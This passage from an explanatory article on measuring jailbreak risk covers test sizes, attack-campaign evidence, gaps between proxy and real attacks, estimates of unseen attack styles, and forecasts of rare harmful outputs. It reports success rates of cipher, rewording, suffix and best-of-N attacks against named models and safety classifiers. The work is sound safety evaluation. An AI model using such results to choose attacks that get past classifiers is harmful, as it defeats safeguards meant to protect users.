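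Kaur calculated how many independent prompts a test without failures needs at different values of p:

| What the clean result should achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Come up by luck less than 5% of the time at rate p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
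| Cut the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts out undecided and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs the last row.

Kaur assumes a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. With that many, a clean result can halve the odds only if p is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Some of the rarest and most dangerous failures may occur less often than that, though nobody has good estimates of their rates. For such failures, Kaur argues that developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence. A judge that counts borderline answers as failures can also help, because it makes the measured event more common.

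Kaur's paper also compares a clean result with a single failure. With 520 prompts, the clean result is the stronger evidence when p is above 0.133%, and the single failure is stronger below that. But when p is above 0.267%, both results favour the lower rate, because a model failing at the higher rate would probably have failed more often. Below 0.267%, the single failure favours the higher rate, so the clean result outweighs contrary evidence only when p is between 0.133% and 0.267%.

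### The size of current tests

Kaur compared eight public test sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts, against these requirements. Seven of the eight are large enough to show that a model's failure rate isn't much higher than 1%. They have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of a clean result below 5% for a model that fails at that rate. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a test the size of AdvBench would come back clean 59% of the time.

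Comparing two models takes many more prompts. If one model fails 1% of the time and another half as often, the chance of detecting the difference would range from 15% to 59% across the eight sets. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model. If the failure rates were 8% and 4%, half of the sets would be large enough.

The audit covers only the sizes of the sets, since Kaur assumed the failure rates. Two of the eight sets don't measure harmful answers to attacks. One tests whether models refuse too many safe requests, and the other consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur also reviewed nine public reports from developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

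### Attacks that distinguish good classifiers from bad ones

A developer can get more evidence from each trial by using attacks that succeed much more often against weak systems than strong ones. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack procedure beats an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it beats an acceptable one. When the procedure fails in n independent trials, the evidence is

evidence in bits = n × |log₂[(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]|

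where each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. In Kaur's invented example, a red-team campaign beats 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then gives 3.17 bits, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts when p is 0.1%. If the campaign beats 85% of acceptable systems, five failed campaigns give only 2.92 bits. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make an attack a good test.

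An attack campaign counts as one trial, even if the tester sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. An independent repeat needs a new tester or a fresh start.

A borrowed universal perturbation can be almost worthless as a test. The altered photographs that Shi and colleagues fitted to one guard model rarely worked on any other. If a perturbation fails against weak and strong guards alike, q₁ and q₀ are both near zero, and by the same formula its failure gives almost no evidence. Kaur recommends measuring q₁ on a system known to be unsafe. For a classifier, a developer could run the same perturbation search against a deliberately weakened copy. If the search fails there too, its failure against the real classifier is little evidence that the classifier is robust.

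### Attacks of a kind the proxies lack

The calculations so far assume that the test attacks and the real ones come from the same population. If they don't, Rahman and colleagues' bound still applies, so a classifier's miss rates on the two populations differ by at most the total variation distance between the populations. A theorem in *MMLA* (2026) about systems that learn from simulated outcomes shows that the difference between two classifiers' miss rates can change by up to twice that distance. If the distance is 0.1, a classifier whose miss rate is 15 percentage points lower than another's on the proxies could still have the higher miss rate on real attacks. Generating more synthetic samples does not remove this error, according to the same paper.

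A tighter range is available when most real attacks resemble the proxies and the rest are of a new kind. Let r be the miss rate on the proxies, p the share of real attacks that are of the new kind, and u the miss rate on those. Then

miss rate on real attacks = (1 − p) × r + p × u

The test doesn't restrict u, so the real miss rate can be anywhere from (1 − p) × r to (1 − p) × r + p. If r is 2% and p is 10%, the range is 1.8% to 11.8%. A rate near the upper end is plausible, since Llama Guard 3 missed 93% of the persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Llama 3. With u = 93%, the real miss rate would be 11.1%.

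The next table shows the upper limit on the real miss rate when the classifier misses none of its proxies. It combines the 95% bound on r with the formula above:

| Share of real attacks of a new kind | 300 proxies | 3,000 proxies | 30,000 proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.98% | 1.10% | 1.01% |
| 10% | 10.89% | 10.09% | 10.01% |

When a tenth of the attacks are of a new kind (p = 10%), using a hundred times as many proxies lowers the limit by less than one percentage point. Adding samples of the new kind to the test would help much more, because it would lower p. An attacker can also choose to use only the new kind, in which case p is 100% and the test sets no limit.

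A developer who has some real attacks can estimate how much they differ from the proxies. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a method in which the developer sorts both sets of attacks into categories fixed in advance, adds up the absolute differences in each category's share, and halves the total. Suppose the proxies are half suffixes and half role-play, while the real attacks are 30% suffixes, 60% role-play and 10% ciphers. The estimate is half of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2. The method ignores differences within each category, so the true distance may be larger.

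Keeping the miss rates separate by category gives a better answer than this one number. If the classifier misses 1% of the suffixes and 3% of the role-play prompts, its average on the proxies is 2%, and a distance of 0.2 allows a real miss rate as high as 22%. When each category is weighted by its real share, the two known styles contribute 2.1 percentage points and the ciphers contribute 0 to 10, so the real rate is between 2.1% and 12.1%. This assumes that real suffixes and role-play prompts are as easy to catch as the proxies.

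Real attacks to compare with are hard to find. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates how often jailbreaks succeed across a large population of users, treats the share of attackers as an adjustable number. It had only about 2,000 harmful behaviours, even after adding variants, and considers that too few to model real users. Kaur found that two public benchmarks differ greatly from 9,089 real chatbot requests, but those requests represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still be close to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection that could settle the question.

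### Estimating the share of unseen styles

The most important number in the formula above, p, concerns attacks that the developer hasn't seen. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing can estimate it from a list of reported attacks:

estimated share of unseen styles = styles reported exactly once ÷ total number of reports

If 12 styles appear exactly once each in 200 reports, the estimated probability p that a new report uses an unseen style is 12 ÷ 200 = 6%. This works because a report removed at random has a style missing from the other 199 only if it was the only one of its style, which is true of 12 reports in 200. If the classifier misses 2% of attacks in known styles, p = 6% gives a real miss rate between 1.9% and 7.9%, depending on how many attacks in unseen styles it misses.

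*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error at about 0.61 ÷ n, where n is the number of reports. With 200 reports, the typical error could therefore be as large as 5.5 percentage points, almost as big as the estimate itself.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using the same ratio to decide when software is ready for release. They show that the ratio overstates the unseen share on average, which is the safer direction, but it can be too low in a particular sample. When they simulated 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the ratio was at least as high as the true share in only 53% of runs.

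The method assumes that each report is an independent draw from a fixed population. Copied jailbreaks violate this assumption. Suppose 150 of the 200 reports are copies of an exploit posted on a forum. The copies make the known styles look dominant, but they are little evidence of what inventive attackers will do. Without them, the estimate is 12 ÷ 50 = 24%. Copying also changes the population quickly, so a style that didn't exist when the developer made the estimate could account for half of all attacks a week later.

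The way reports are collected also affects the estimate. A developer mostly hears about attacks that the classifier caught, so a style that always gets through may never appear in the list. Bounty programmes that pay only for new findings discourage repeats, so nearly every style may appear only once, in which case the estimate will be close to 100%.

An operator also can't replace the reports with generated attacks. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas contrast their method with earlier work that applied the ratio to fuzzing, in which a program feeds random inputs to software to find bugs. There, the ratio estimates how likely the fuzzer is to find something new, which depends on the fuzzer and not on how people use the software. Similarly, if an operator applied the ratio to a generator of universal perturbations, it would estimate how often that generator produces something new.

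Nobody appears to have published a Good–Turing estimate for jailbreaks. The closest work is *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026), which estimates the share of a machine-learning system's real use that its data covers poorly. It studies hospital records and sensors that recognise human movement. The estimate depends heavily on how finely the cases are divided. On one set of sensor data, dividing cases by sensor tilt and movement intensity as well as activity type raised the number of categories from 14 to 78, and also raised the share of poorly covered cases. An estimate for jailbreaks would have the same problem, since almost every jailbreak would be in an unseen style if each distinct wording counted as a style, and none would be if the only styles were "gibberish" and "readable".

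### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Even if the test attacks come from the right population, a small test will probably miss the rarest successes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst query in a large deployment will be from a test in which no query succeeds. A model can refuse a request 999 times and comply once, so they measure the probability that each query produces the harmful output. The method works as follows:

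1. Calculate this probability P for each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log P), which rises with P.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries.

In an invented example, the line passes through a score of −1.5 for the worst query in 100 (a 1.1% chance of success) and −1 for the worst in 1,000 (6.6%). The score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the worst query in 100,000 should score 0, a 37% chance of success.

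The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share of values above a high level falls roughly exponentially as the level rises.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using 100,000 queries that another model wrote for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They made each forecast from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared it with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Overall, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

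Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers expect the method to extend to millions or billions of queries, but did not test it at that scale.

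The method assumes that test queries and later ones come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when the test lacks a rare kind of input. It separates the forecast error into random noise, error that arises because the true curve isn't straight, and error from rare inputs that appear only after deployment. The last kind of error always makes the forecast too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability of an offensive reply for all eleven models tested.

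Schwarzer and Niekum also built a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Most of the attack prompts came from templates, but 0.32% carried optimised suffixes, which were much more dangerous. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no suffix, while a deployment of 891 contains about three on average. A method that uses only the templates can't predict the suffixes' success if the two have little in common. They therefore fine-tuned the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, which cut the squared error of the forecasts about sixtyfold. The training data included the suffix attacks, so this doesn't solve the problem of unknown attack styles.

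Developers can also estimate the probability of rare failures without extrapolating. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling answers from a version of the model made unsafe on purpose, which gives harmful answers often, then reweighting them by how likely the original model is to give them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. If one prompt in ten reaches a moderate level of bad behaviour, one in ten of those reaches a severe level, and one in ten of those reaches the target level, the probability of reaching the target is 0.1%. Their method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they measured runaway and repetitive output rather than jailbreaks.

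All such estimates depend on the prompt distribution the researchers choose, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading theirs as rates in real use. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, likewise calculate confidence intervals for the chance of a catastrophic answer in conversations drawn from distributions they define. For the worst model, the lower bound was as high as 70%. This is a strong finding about those conversations, but it doesn't bound the risk from attackers who write different ones.

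### Many tries at the same request

A deployment can also be larger than a test because attackers repeat themselves. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the share of requests that succeed at least once in N tries from a smaller number of tries n:

success rate after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate after n tries) × (n ÷ N)^α

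α describes how quickly the share of requests with no successful attack falls as the number of tries grows. For example, if 40% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 70% should succeed within 1,000. Counting the successes on each request in the small test gives an estimate of α. Predictions made this way for 1,000 tries, using data from 100, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

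Different attacks have different values of α, so their ranking can change with the number of tries. On one try against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text succeeded less often than an attack generated by a trained model, but by 15 tries it succeeded more often. A developer who uses single-try results to choose the strongest proxy may therefore choose one that is weaker over many tries, which is how a persistent attacker would work. Feng and colleagues caution that α applies to one set of requests and may be different for another.

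### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Comparing two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another would fail the first condition, however many patients took part.

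Chouldechova and colleagues reran an earlier experiment and showed that many tries can make a weak attack look strong. They sent 160 requests to Llama 2 with no jailbreak and sampled 50 answers to each, with the model set to vary its answers widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The earlier study had tested 17 jailbreak methods on this model, also with about 50 tries. The best reached 88%, but most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a new jailbreak should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

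The second condition fails when the test requests don't match the harm researchers say they are measuring. The same earlier study reported that over 80% of its political requests succeeded against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. If a safety classifier were tested on such requests, each one it correctly let through would be counted as a miss.

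Because a judge's errors can differ between systems, the researchers also recommend reporting its accuracy separately for each model and each attack.

### One setting of an attack

Most attacks have settings, such as the template that a second language model follows when it rewords requests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, show how much a result can depend on them. They tested a rewording attack with nine settings and a cipher attack with 36, using the same 100 harmful requests. The table shows the average success rate over all settings, the rate for the best one, and the share of requests that succeeded with at least one setting:

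| Attack | Target model | Average setting | Best setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Rewording | Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Cipher | Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Cipher | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Cipher | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

A published best result can overstate how often a typical attempt succeeds and understate what a patient attacker can do. The best cipher setting succeeded five to seven times as often as the average one. But different settings succeeded on different requests, so on Llama-3.1-8B, an attacker who tried all 36 would succeed on more than twice as many requests as one who used only the best.

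The last two columns correspond to the risks that Mummadi and colleagues defined for images. If the allowed changes are the settings of one attack, the "best setting" column gives the universal risk and the last column gives the per-input risk. A developer who tests a classifier with one strong universal perturbation measures something like the "best setting" column.

Maple and colleagues recommend reporting all three figures. Some of the increase in the last column comes from having more tries, since 36 settings give an attacker 36 chances at each request. Giving the best setting 36 tries would show how much of the increase comes from the variety of settings.
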